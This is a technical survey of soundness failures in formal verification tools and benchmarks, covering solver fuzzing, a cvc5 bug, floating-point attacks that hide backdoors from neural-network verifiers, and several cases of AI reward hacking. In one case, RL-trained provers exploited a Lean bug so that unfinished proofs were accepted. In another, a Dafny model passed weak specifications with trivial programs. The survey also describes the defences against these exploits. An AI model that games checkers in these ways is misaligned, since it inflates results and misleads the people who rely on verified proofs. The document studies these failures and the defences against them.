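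Winterer, Zhang and Su introduced semantic fusion in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020). In about four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs, in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Their next tool, OpFuzz, changed operators in existing formulas, for example replacing "less than" with "greater than", and compared the answers of different solvers. In a year of testing, it found 819 confirmed bugs of all kinds.

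### Fuzzing with language models

Solvers keep gaining new features, and people have to rewrite older fuzzers by hand to cover them. Language models can help, but when researchers asked them for complete formulas, about half were invalid. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) instead had GPT-4 write small programs that generate pieces of formulas.

GPT-4 read the documentation for a feature, summarized its grammar and wrote a generator. It then corrected the generator until all 20 sample pieces were valid or ten rounds had passed. After that, the fuzzer worked without the language model. It took formulas that had once triggered bugs and replaced some of their parts with newly generated ones.

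Reusing the old structure proved important. One cvc5 bug occurred only when the formula contained the phrase "there exists an f", even though f appeared nowhere else in the formula. The phrase changed the path the solver took through its code.

The fuzzer gave each formula to both Z3 and cvc5. If one solver returned a solution and the other reported that none existed, the fuzzer substituted the proposed values into the formula. If they satisfied it, the solver that had answered "unsatisfiable" was wrong. This test does not work for features that only one solver supports, so for those Sun and colleagues compared different versions of the same solver. That comparison cannot expose a bug that every version contains.

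About ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports. Developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 when the paper appeared.

| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 |
| Proposed solution does not satisfy the formula | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" | 3 | 1 |

The last row includes only four soundness bugs, compared with 29 in the first semantic fusion campaign. The lower count does not show that solvers gave fewer wrong answers by 2025. Winterer's team designed their method to expose wrong answers, whereas Sun and colleagues also targeted new features, where crashes may be more common. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a campaign finds depends on how reliable the tool is, how thoroughly others have already fuzzed it and how good the new method is.

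A campaign that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If ten million independent random formulas produce no wrong answers, we can be 95% confident that the error rate for such formulas is below about three in ten million, but that bound does not apply to formulas an attacker chooses. In Sun and colleagues' 24-hour comparison, each fuzzer's coverage of the solver code levelled off after about 20 hours. By then, most runs had reached less than half of the code, partly because the researchers left optional features turned off. Three of the Z3 bugs they found had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

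### From a wrong "unsatisfiable" to a false proof of safety

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* shows how a solver's mistake reaches the user. The company found the bug while trying out NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, and some protect large sums in cryptocurrency.

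NAVe translates a program into equations over a finite field, in which numbers wrap around at a very large prime. It adds a description of a safety violation and uses cvc5 to search for a solution. If cvc5 returns "unsatisfiable", no violation is possible and NAVe reports that the program is safe.

One of cvc5's methods looks for sums of the form b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on, which programs use to build a number from binary digits. If each of the n digits is 0 or 1, the sum must be less than 2ⁿ, so when an equation sets it to 2ⁿ or more, the solver can stop and report that no solution exists.

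The rule is correct for binary digits, but cvc5 applied it before checking that the variables were limited to 0 and 1. TBTL reduced the failure to this equation:

```
2a + b = 4
```

The formula has two variables, and 4 is 2², so cvc5 answered "unsatisfiable". But a = 2, b = 0 is a solution, and so is a = 0, b = 4.

Suppose a program contains the equation 2a + b = 4, and b must never be 4. The verifier queries the solver for a solution in which b = 4. One exists, but if the faulty rule applies, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" because of the equation alone, and the verifier reports an unsafe program as safe. The verifier would also confirm that b is always 4, because the solver wrongly treats the program's equations as having no solutions.

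A simple safeguard is for the verifier to check, before testing any safety property, that the program's equations have a solution by themselves. If the solver reports that they don't but the program runs normally, then either the solver or the translation into equations is wrong. This check would have caught the error in TBTL's example, but it would miss a bug that appears only after the verifier adds the description of a violation. A checkable certificate would give broader protection.

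The fix moved six lines of code so that cvc5 checks the variables before it applies the rule. The cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026. According to TBTL, Picus, another verifier for zero-knowledge programs, also uses the affected method, so the misplaced check could have produced false results in at least two tools.

### Tests of program verifiers

Researchers test a program verifier's translation from code to formulas with the same two methods they use for solvers.

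Comparing tools is the simpler method. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) reports soundness and precision problems in four analyzers after comparing their verdicts. According to Lean's 2026 slides, the reason for having several kernels is that disagreements between them reveal bugs that no kernel would catch alone.

In *Testing Dafny*, Irfan and colleagues (2022) generated random Dafny programs with preconditions, postconditions and assertions whose correct verdicts they already knew. A program that should fail but passes reveals a soundness bug in the verifier. They also compiled each program into several languages and compared the results. Dafny's developers confirmed 31 bugs across the verifier and the compilers. The programs contained no loops, so the campaign did not test how Dafny handles loop invariants, which proofs like that of `Max` depend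 on.

Donaldson, who has also helped fuzz Dafny, considers compiler bugs especially treacherous because neither the proof nor a source code review reveals them.

Older tools for other languages had similar problems. Researchers tested the analysis platform Frama-C on random C programs generated by Csmith, and Frama-C's developers fixed fifty bugs as a result. Frama-C also exposed faults in Csmith, which was supposed to avoid undefined behaviour but generated some programs that had it.

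Many of the bugs that fuzzers find cannot produce a false proof. The fuzzer AValAnCHE, described in *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026), generates grammatically correct but otherwise useless programs for the verifier VerCors. A verifier that crashes on such a program has not accepted it, so the crash mainly wastes the user's time.

But an attacker can sometimes turn a harmless failure into a serious one. Donaldson and his colleagues did this with Equifuzz, a fuzzer for commercial tools that check whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Equifuzz generates a complicated design that is equivalent to a trivial one by construction.

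Equifuzz exposed several bugs in major commercial tools, some that made a checker fail to prove something true and others that made it prove something false. Suppose a complicated design always outputs 5, but the checker fails to prove this and gives a counterexample in which the output is 7. The tester then runs the checker again to see whether it can prove that the design outputs 7. If it can, the bug is of the second kind. Engineers rely on such tools when they approve chip designs for production. The developers have since fixed the bugs Equifuzz found.

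Despite this work, Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much real danger. His doubt is reasonable for ordinary use, since the inputs that expose such bugs are often strange programs that no engineer would write. But a model trained against the verifier can be rewarded for finding those inputs, so his doubt does not apply in that case.

### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

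Other verifiers check neural networks instead of ordinary programs. A typical task is to prove that a network that recognizes a stop sign will still recognize it if every pixel changes slightly. Many of these verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

The standard 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

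```
(2^53 + 1) - 2^53 = 0
(2^53 - 2^53) + 1 = 1
```

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to be both sound and complete. They built networks with weights of very different sizes, so that rounding made part of the network disappear from the verifier's calculation. MIPVerify then certified a network that behaved quite differently when a particular pattern appeared in the image. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but it does not rule out others.

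An attacker does not always need to design the network. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that others had trained in the usual way. They looked for images that the verifier only just certified as safe, where a tiny rounding error could change the outcome. They then found slightly altered versions of these images that the network misclassified, although the verifier had certified that none existed. They also constructed networks that caused false results in a second type of verifier, which computes limits on the network's output.

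*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a verifier can still be wrong about what a computer will output, even if it accounts for its own rounding so that its limits always contain the exact result. In the example above, such a verifier correctly concludes that the exact answer is 1, but a computer that calculates in the order of the first line gets 0.

They built networks that use such differences to detect the precision and order of calculations on the machine running them. These networks can behave well under the conditions the verifier assumes but badly on the user's machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

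To close the gap, a verifier would have to cover every result that the real machine might produce, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute. Operators can make the task easier by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of operations before verification. This often reduces speed, because graphics processors get some of their speed from adding numbers in whatever order is convenient, which can change from one run to the next.

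## Observations of models rewarded for passing a checker

A model trained with reinforcement learning can find a flaw in a checker by chance, without looking for one as a bug hunter would, and training then reinforces the behavior that exploited it. Researchers have documented this in Lean, where a model learned to leave proofs unfinished without triggering a warning, and in Dafny, where a model learned to satisfy specifications that required almost nothing.

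### How a lucky accident becomes a habit

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes a typical training setup. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write Lean proofs. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. A proof earned a reward of 1 if the checking software accepted it and 0 otherwise, so a false proof that the software accepted earned as much as a genuine one.

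The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each proof with the others for the same problem. In its usual form, it gives each proof this score:

```
score = (reward - group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

A positive score makes the model more likely to write such a proof again, and a negative score makes it less likely. In a group of 32, the scores work out as follows:

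| Accepted proofs in the group | Score of each accepted proof | Score of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.6 | −0.2 |
| 16 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 31 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
| 0 or 32 | No signal | No signal |

The formula reinforces a proof most strongly when all other attempts at the same problem fail. This often favors a rare exploit, because the model produces no genuine proofs for a problem that is too hard for it. On an easy problem, the formula reinforces the exploit no more than it reinforces the genuine proofs.

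DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 proofs per round, so it could encounter even a rare flaw within a few rounds. Each false acceptance would make the next more likely.

Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that were difficult but solvable for an earlier version of the model. This should discourage exploits, since it removes problems on which only an exploit could earn a reward. But if the same checker decided which problems were solvable, a problem that the model had "solved" only through an exploit would have stayed in the training set.

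In an earlier training stage, DeepSeek also added accepted proofs to the examples that the model learned to imitate. If such a collection includes a false proof, any model trained on the collection can learn the trick that got the proof accepted.

### The "apply?" exploit

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that their largest model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. A version about a hundredth of the size solved 13 problems the large one missed, which they attributed to a skill the small model discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and the appendix includes two proofs that use it.

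Both proofs were unfinished. They used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for theorems that might prove the current goal. If none does, Lean lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, so that users don't get an error about a goal they are still working on. Lean normally prints a warning that the theorem uses `sorry`.

Lean's "sorry" warning disappeared when the proof contained a second fault. A proof that uses `Cardinal.toNat` can contain a universe level that the theorem's statement does not mention. Lean cannot store a theorem with this mismatch and should report an error. But when the proof also contained `apply?`, Lean hid both the error and the warning, and left the theorem out of its environment. DeepSeek's software received neither message and gave the reward.

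For the false claim that any two whole numbers n and m are equal, a proof in this style converts each number to a set size and back, which leaves it unchanged. It then has to show that the two results are equal, which is the original claim, and leaves that step to `apply?`. The conversion does nothing except introduce the extra universe level.

Training can produce such a combination without the model planning it. A proof that used `apply?` alone triggered the warning and received no reward. If the proof also happened to use `Cardinal.toNat`, it received a reward of 1, so training reinforced the use of both together.

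### Discovery and extent

Jiang (2025) opened a discussion of *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum on 30 April. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that both proofs in the appendix relied on `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. Jason Rute noticed that the proof he looked at ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through another team's checking software, the Kimina Lean Server, which flagged it as incomplete. Pietro Monticone confirmed that neither proof was complete in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used.

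The forum identified three affected solutions:

- **Putnam 2005 A4**, where the main calculation would fail even if "sorry" replaced `apply?`;
- **Putnam 2007 B4**, where a step before `apply?` contains an error;
- **an inequality between sums and products** in the validation set of miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems.

A text search found `apply?` in no other miniF2F solution DeepSeek released. Discounting the one that contains it lowers the validation score by about 0.4 percentage points and leaves the headline test score of 88.9% unchanged.

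The damage to the PutnamBench result was harder to judge because DeepSeek had not yet released those proofs. The evidence cast doubt mainly on the small model's 13 additional solutions, since Ren and colleagues had found the `Cardinal.toNat` pattern noticeably absent from the large model's output. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, was therefore too sweeping when he wrote that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

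The forum's test results seem contradictory because they involve two different bugs. Thomas Zhu found the second while investigating the proofs. It made `#print axioms` report no axioms for an unfinished theorem. Rute first took this to mean that the model had also found a way around `#print axioms`, but later called his posts too sensationalist.

| Lean version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9.0 | `apply?` alone on a simple false claim | Warning appears |
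| 4.9.0 | The affected miniF2F proof | No warning |
| 4.18.0 | The same miniF2F proof | Warning appears |
| 4.18.0 | The separate `#print axioms` fault | Absent |
| 4.19.0-rc3 | The separate `#print axioms` fault | Present |

DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which had the `apply?` bug. The fault Zhu described appeared only in a much later release, so it cannot have helped the model. Auguste Poiroux ran the two tests of the miniF2F proof with nearly the same interface software, which suggests that the missing warning came from Lean itself. The tests do not show which release first restored the warning.

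The kernel never accepted a false theorem, so this was not a soundness bug. SafeVerify and Comparator should both reject these proofs, because each tool looks for the required theorem in the submission and would not find it. A kernel re-check alone would not be enough because, as Rute explained in GasStationManager's thread, if Lean has deleted a theorem, the kernel can correctly report no errors in what remains.

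### The habit persists under tree search

More than a year later, the small DeepSeek model was still writing such proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of using it on PutnamBench without further training. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes many complete proofs. In tree search, it first proposes plans, and the search gives more attempts to plans that lead to accepted proofs or that a second model call rates highly.

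Vamshi and Yang added `#print axioms` to every accepted proof and compiled it again. They removed any solution whose theorem depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` uses.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
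| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With whole-proof sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of the five solutions passed the audit. The audit also reversed the ranking of two models of similar size. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to solve 44 problems, compared with 36 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. The corrected counts were 25 and 36.

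Tree search produced more false proofs than whole-proof sampling, but also more genuine ones. At 128 attempts, about 43% of the proofs from tree search were false, compared with 44% from whole-proof sampling. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search method, and a single run on one benchmark could not establish whether it was responsible.

The audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover or from a third model, Kimina-Prover, on any of the four benchmarks. DeepSeek's model produced none on the other three benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suggest that on the physics benchmarks it knew too little physics to write the Lean code the trick requires.

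It is unclear whether this was the same bug as in the original exploit, where Lean did not store the theorem. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, and `#print axioms` could list the axioms of their false theorems, so Lean had stored the theorems. They used the Kimina Lean Server, which had flagged DeepSeek's printed proof in 2025 but accepted the new ones, so a checker that catches one version of an exploit can evidently miss a similar one.

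### A Dafny model that satisfied weak specifications

In the Lean case, the checking software failed to report an incomplete proof. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), reports a similar problem that occurred even though the verifier worked correctly.

Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues and tested it on 265 others. Each prompt contained an informal description, a formal specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled without verifying. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification earned 0.

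The average reward on the test tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. This average includes partial rewards for programs that compiled but did not verify, so by the end the model had verified programs for between 53% and 58% of the tasks, depending on how many programs only compiled.

Many of these programs probably did not do what the description asked. Tan examined the outputs that the training software had saved at regular intervals for five test prompts. The programs became very short and changed little between checkpoints, and some satisfied the specification without solving the task, which Tan calls specification hacking. The five prompts show how specification hacking works but are too few to measure how much of the gain came from it.

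One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, should have required a calculation from the inputs. Its only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. Without its precondition, the program that Dafny accepted amounts to this:

```
method CowbellPacking(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

A program that always returns zero meets a specification that requires only a non-negative result. The proof is valid even though the program is useless. The specification would have to define the correct result for each input to exclude this program.

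Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after some land has been set aside. Here the specification gave the answer away:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}

method FarmArea(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

The model only had to call the function that appeared in the postcondition. For a 5-by-4 field, the method returns 12, as the specification requires.

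The cowbell program would mislead a user who relied on it. The farm program is correct if the formula is, and a programmer might reasonably write it the same way. But the program is still a problem for training and benchmarks, because the model earns full reward without working out the formula.

### Training after the filter

Tan next had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on how faithfully the specification expressed the task, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. On these, the small model's average reward rose from 0.3% to a peak of 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

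In another experiment, Tan gave a larger model, Qwen3-30B, up to four attempts per task and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of test tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

The thesis's abstract reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these are the final scores of two different runs. The second run used a larger model, more attempts and a different measure of success, so the comparison does not show how much the error messages helped. They seem to have helped little with repairs, since 87 of the 90 successes in the saved test runs came on the first attempt.

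The 31.1% may also include some specification hacking, because the filter depended on a language model's ratings and allowed mild leaks.

Filtering has a cost too. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a useful group is:

```
1 - p^K - (1 - p)^K
```

If a model has a 20% chance of passing a task on each attempt, it has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.3%, that falls to 2.4%. Weak specifications therefore make training look fast partly because they provide many tasks that the model can sometimes pass. Tan proposes starting with faithful but easier tasks and raising the difficulty as the model improves.

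### Screens for known cheats

Each screen that Bursuc and colleagues used stops an obvious cheat but allows a less obvious one, as do the similar screens in Tan's software.

| Cheat | Screen | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the proof with "sorry" or `assume(false)` | Reject answers that contain these terms | A tactic such as `apply?` can insert "sorry" itself |
| Replace a postcondition with "true", or add a precondition that few inputs meet | Compare the specification with the original | The original may already be too weak |
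| Call a function that gives the answer | Mark it as "ghost", so that compiled code cannot call it | The model can copy the formula |

Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model could comment out the specification. The model fills several gaps in a file, and the specification may lie between two of them. If the model opens a comment in the first gap and closes it in the second, the verifier ignores everything in between, including the specification. The researchers did not see any model do this.

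A model asked to verify an existing program could substitute a simpler one. DafnyPro, a system in which language models add proof annotations to Dafny programs, guards against this by checking that the original program is unchanged. One way to check this is to remove the invariants and other annotations from both versions and compare what remains. The check does not help when the model is meant to write the program itself.

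Locking the specification is necessary because a model could otherwise replace a difficult task with a trivial one. But it would not have prevented either of Tan's examples, because the model didn't change either specification.

### Checking during and after training

Two quick checks inside the reward would have blocked the Lean exploit, one confirming that the required theorem exists with the right statement and the other that it uses only permitted axioms. Running Comparator on every training proof would be safer but would take a lot of compute. As a compromise, Rute proposed in GasStationManager's thread that training use a fast checker, with stricter tools checking samples from time to time, and that all published results have to pass the strict check.

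Regularly rechecking a random sample of accepted proofs with a stricter checker works well against an exploit that training has made common. If 0.5% of accepted proofs use the exploit and the stricter checker can detect it, developers who recheck 1,000 proofs have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one case. A sample is much less likely to catch an exploit when it first appears, so it makes sense to also recheck every proof of a problem that the model had never solved before.

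GasStationManager suggested adding false theorems to the training problems as "canaries". Any accepted proof of one would reveal a flaw in the checker. Developers could also include a theorem together with its negation and see whether the model "proves" both.

Rute doubted that a language model would seriously attempt to prove an obviously false statement, so the false theorems used as canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model that claims to prove a canary, they may end up selecting models that exploit the checker only on other problems. Penalties carry a similar risk. In the later Dafny run, Tan deducted 0.5 for a detected cheat, which discourages the cheats on the list, but undetected cheats still earned full reward.

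Another proposal was to have a second language model read each proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager tried this on the false miniF2F proof, and both OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 identified `apply?` as a problem. But both rejected a valid proof because they could not follow its tactics. According to Zhu, o3 also invented several errors in the false proof. Such a model could help decide which proofs need a stricter check, but it would be a poor source of rewards.

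Audits after training correct the published score but do not change the model, so people who download it also get its learned behavior, as Vamshi and Yang's results show. They describe their audit as kernel-level, but it uses `#print axioms`, which can expose only a hidden "sorry" or another unwanted axiom, not a forged record like Limperg's `falso`.

*ProofGate*, a tool for auditing published Lean proofs, combines an axiom check with a list of banned tactics, a search for counterexamples and a score for how well the formal statement matches the original problem. The search and the score address false and mistranslated statements, which an axiom check cannot detect.

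### Learned exploitation and intent

Neither case shows that a model intended to deceive anyone. Zhu remarked that a model only has to write `apply?` once to discover that it works, and the tactic is an ordinary part of Lean that a model could easily learn from examples.

The surviving evidence shows little about the model's reasoning. Rute suggested in GasStationManager's thread that the model may have "thought" `apply?` was a legitimate step, but nobody there had seen its reasoning. There may be no reasoning to see for the 13 PutnamBench solutions, because the small model was running in a mode that writes the proof directly.

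Rute also wondered why the model had not used the trick more often, since the trick could "solve" almost anything. A model deliberately using it to maximize its score would presumably have done so. Leni Aniva suggested that training had not gone on long enough for one strategy to take over.

In their Dafny experiments, Bursuc and colleagues normally gave models only the formal specification, and they counted a trivial program as a correct answer to a weak specification. Tan's prompts also described the intended task, so the model had information that it did not use in its answer. The reward still depended only on the formal specification, so training would have favoured the trivial program whether or not the model could tell that it was wrong.

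Breitner remarked that he had yet to see an agent try to exploit Lean without being asked. The DeepSeek case is compatible with this if "try" implies a purpose. It would be better evidence of purpose if a model wrote in its reasoning that a proof was invalid and submitted it anyway, or used an exploit only when told that the checker was weak.

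## Audits of specifications and formal statements

Even a better verifier would have accepted the cowbell program in Tan's experiment, because the specification was too weak. Finding out how common such specifications are requires examining the formal statements themselves, which several teams did in 2026 for benchmarks that people use to compare provers and code generators.

### How a correct proof can miss its purpose

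A misformalization can make a task too easy, impossible or meaningless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues distinguish statements that leave out part of the informal problem from statements that express part of it wrongly. Fixing the first kind requires adding the missing content, while fixing the second requires correcting the translation.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | A claim about the midpoints of 997 points does not say that the points are distinct | The statement is false, so nobody can prove it |
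| Missing conclusion | A problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, but the statement has only the inequality | A proof solves half the problem |
| Contradictory hypotheses | A statement assumes an equation for all numbers that fails for zero | Anyone can prove it, whatever it concludes |
| Wrong domain | A formula that needs negative numbers uses natural numbers | The statement means something else |
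| Weak postcondition | A program may return any number that is not negative | A useless program passes |
| Impossible postcondition | A program has to return the root of x³ + 2 as an exact fraction | No program passes |

Omitting a hypothesis from a formal statement is sometimes harmless. In the benchmark ProofNet, the Lean version of a textbook exercise on linear maps omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, but it is still true and is more general than the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the omission because they consider the condition essential. However, the exercise only needs every subspace to have a complement, which the axiom of choice guarantees in any dimension, and Lean's standard axioms include choice.

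An innocent-looking omission can also make a theorem vacuous. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive whole number n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ, so that a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₆ = 64, for example. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. With the names changed, the Lean version looks like this:

```
theorem index_divides_term (a : ℕ → ℕ)
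    (h : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

The word "positive" has disappeared. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the hypothesis `h` also covers n = 0, with this result:

1. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum on the left is 0.
2. The right-hand side is 2⁰, which is 1.
3. The hypothesis therefore asserts that 0 = 1, and the theorem follows whatever its conclusion is.

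A correct version of the theorem has to exclude zero from both `h` and the conclusion. Restricting only `h` to positive n would change the theorem from vacuous to false. The conclusion would still require 0 to divide a₀, which is true only if a₀ is 0, and nothing in the problem determines a₀.

CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorial problems, had a similar fault involving zero. One of its problems involved an infinite repeating word with shortest period N. To express "shortest", the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But every word matches itself after a shift of 0 letters, so 0 counts as a period and the hypothesis is contradictory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that only derives this contradiction. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

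Lean's conventions for undefined operations can change the meaning of a statement too. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines division by 0 and the square root of a negative number to be 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, and division of natural numbers rounds down. These conventions cannot lead to a proof of `False`. They cause trouble only when the person writing a statement has ordinary arithmetic in mind.

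Another FormalMath problem defines M as the numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for every b from 1 to 4.

| Set | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2, 5, 10, 17, … | 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
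| N | 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, … | 5, 10, 17, … |

In the theorem, N contains M, but in the Lean statement, M contains N, so no prover can solve this problem.

### Five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 checkers as Lean metaprograms to look for such faults in FormalMath, CombiBench, ProofNet, miniF2F and ProverBench. When a checker finds a division, for instance, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and warns only if the proof fails. Other checkers try to disprove the theorem with concrete values or to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

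The audit covered 13 variants of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed.

The audit's findings include duplicates and false warnings, so they do not show that nearly half the problems are defective. The audit counts forks separately, and seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F. Two of these contain the same formal statements in different groupings, so the same 74 findings appear twice. A single statement can also trigger several warnings. When Ammanamanchi's team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, they found that 13 concerned operations that the statement had already made safe.

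Of the 398 confirmed findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. The checker reports any axiom added to a file, whether it is true or false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an axiom that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true. An added axiom is still a fault in a benchmark, since a prover can cite it in place of a proof, but it does not make the problem false or vacuous. The remaining findings are more serious and include 79 theorems that the checkers disproved, again with forks counted separately.

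To see how defects affect scores, the team hand-corrected 20 problems with confirmed faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The team chose these problems because they were defective, so the experiment does not show how much a whole benchmark's score would change.

Other defects raise scores. Some statements in ProofNet are weaker than the textbook exercises they formalize, and provers solved fewer of them after people repaired the statements for a version called ProofNet#. These defects can partly offset impossible problems, which lower scores, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence of the benchmark's quality.

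Some faults in a formal statement become apparent only when someone proves it. Harmonic's theorem-proving system Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof of a hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

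If a language model mistypes a variable's name while translating a problem, Lean's auto-implicit feature may treat the new name as an additional variable, and the file then compiles without an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors prevent this common fault by turning the feature off, so that the mistyped name stops the compilation.

### Counterexamples and satisfiability

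A counterexample search looks for values that make a theorem's hypotheses true and its conclusion false. The search in the Lean audit tried small cases such as the integers from −10 to 10. Finding a counterexample proves that the theorem is false, but finding none is only weak evidence that it is true, because the counterexample may be larger. The method also cannot detect a statement that is true but too weak, such as an inequality that omits the required cases of equality.

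A satisfiability check tests whether the hypotheses can all hold at once. The audit's version uses simple tactics to try to prove that they cannot. If these tactics fail, the hypotheses may still be contradictory in a way that takes a longer proof to show.

Looking for an example that satisfies the hypotheses is more reliable. For the sequence in the worked example, a benchmark author could start with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 6, and would soon discover that no choice works for n = 0. A complete example proves that the theorem is not vacuous, but the hypotheses may still be wrong. For instance, a precondition that mistakenly allows only lists with one element also has an example.

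### Programs verified against almost nothing

Programs can pass verification at a high rate without having any real specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published pipeline in which a language model writes a Dafny program and Dafny then translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each task in three sets of programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs.

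| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

In the test behind the last row, a program passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues stress that this test is syntactic and does not measure vacuity. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` completely specifies a program that doubles a number, but the program fails the test because the postcondition mentions no named predicate or function. A program whose postcondition uses a predicate from the file passes even if that predicate is true of everything.

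The middle row is easier to interpret. About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing directly about their results. It had still proved some useful properties, such as that each method terminates.

The cause was probably the pipeline's prompt, although Vempaty and colleagues did not test this separately. Its example shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program that lists expected outputs in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only at run time. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report such results more than they blame the pipeline. Most of the programs were good, but the evidence for this came from HumanEval's standard tests, which 92.6% passed, and not from the 99.1% acceptance rate.

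Requiring a named specification does not solve the problem either. Vempaty's team built VCG, a pipeline that rejects any component that fails the name test. In VCG's Rust version, every part of a fully verified program has an accepted Dafny proof. The team then ran the programs on hidden tests.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
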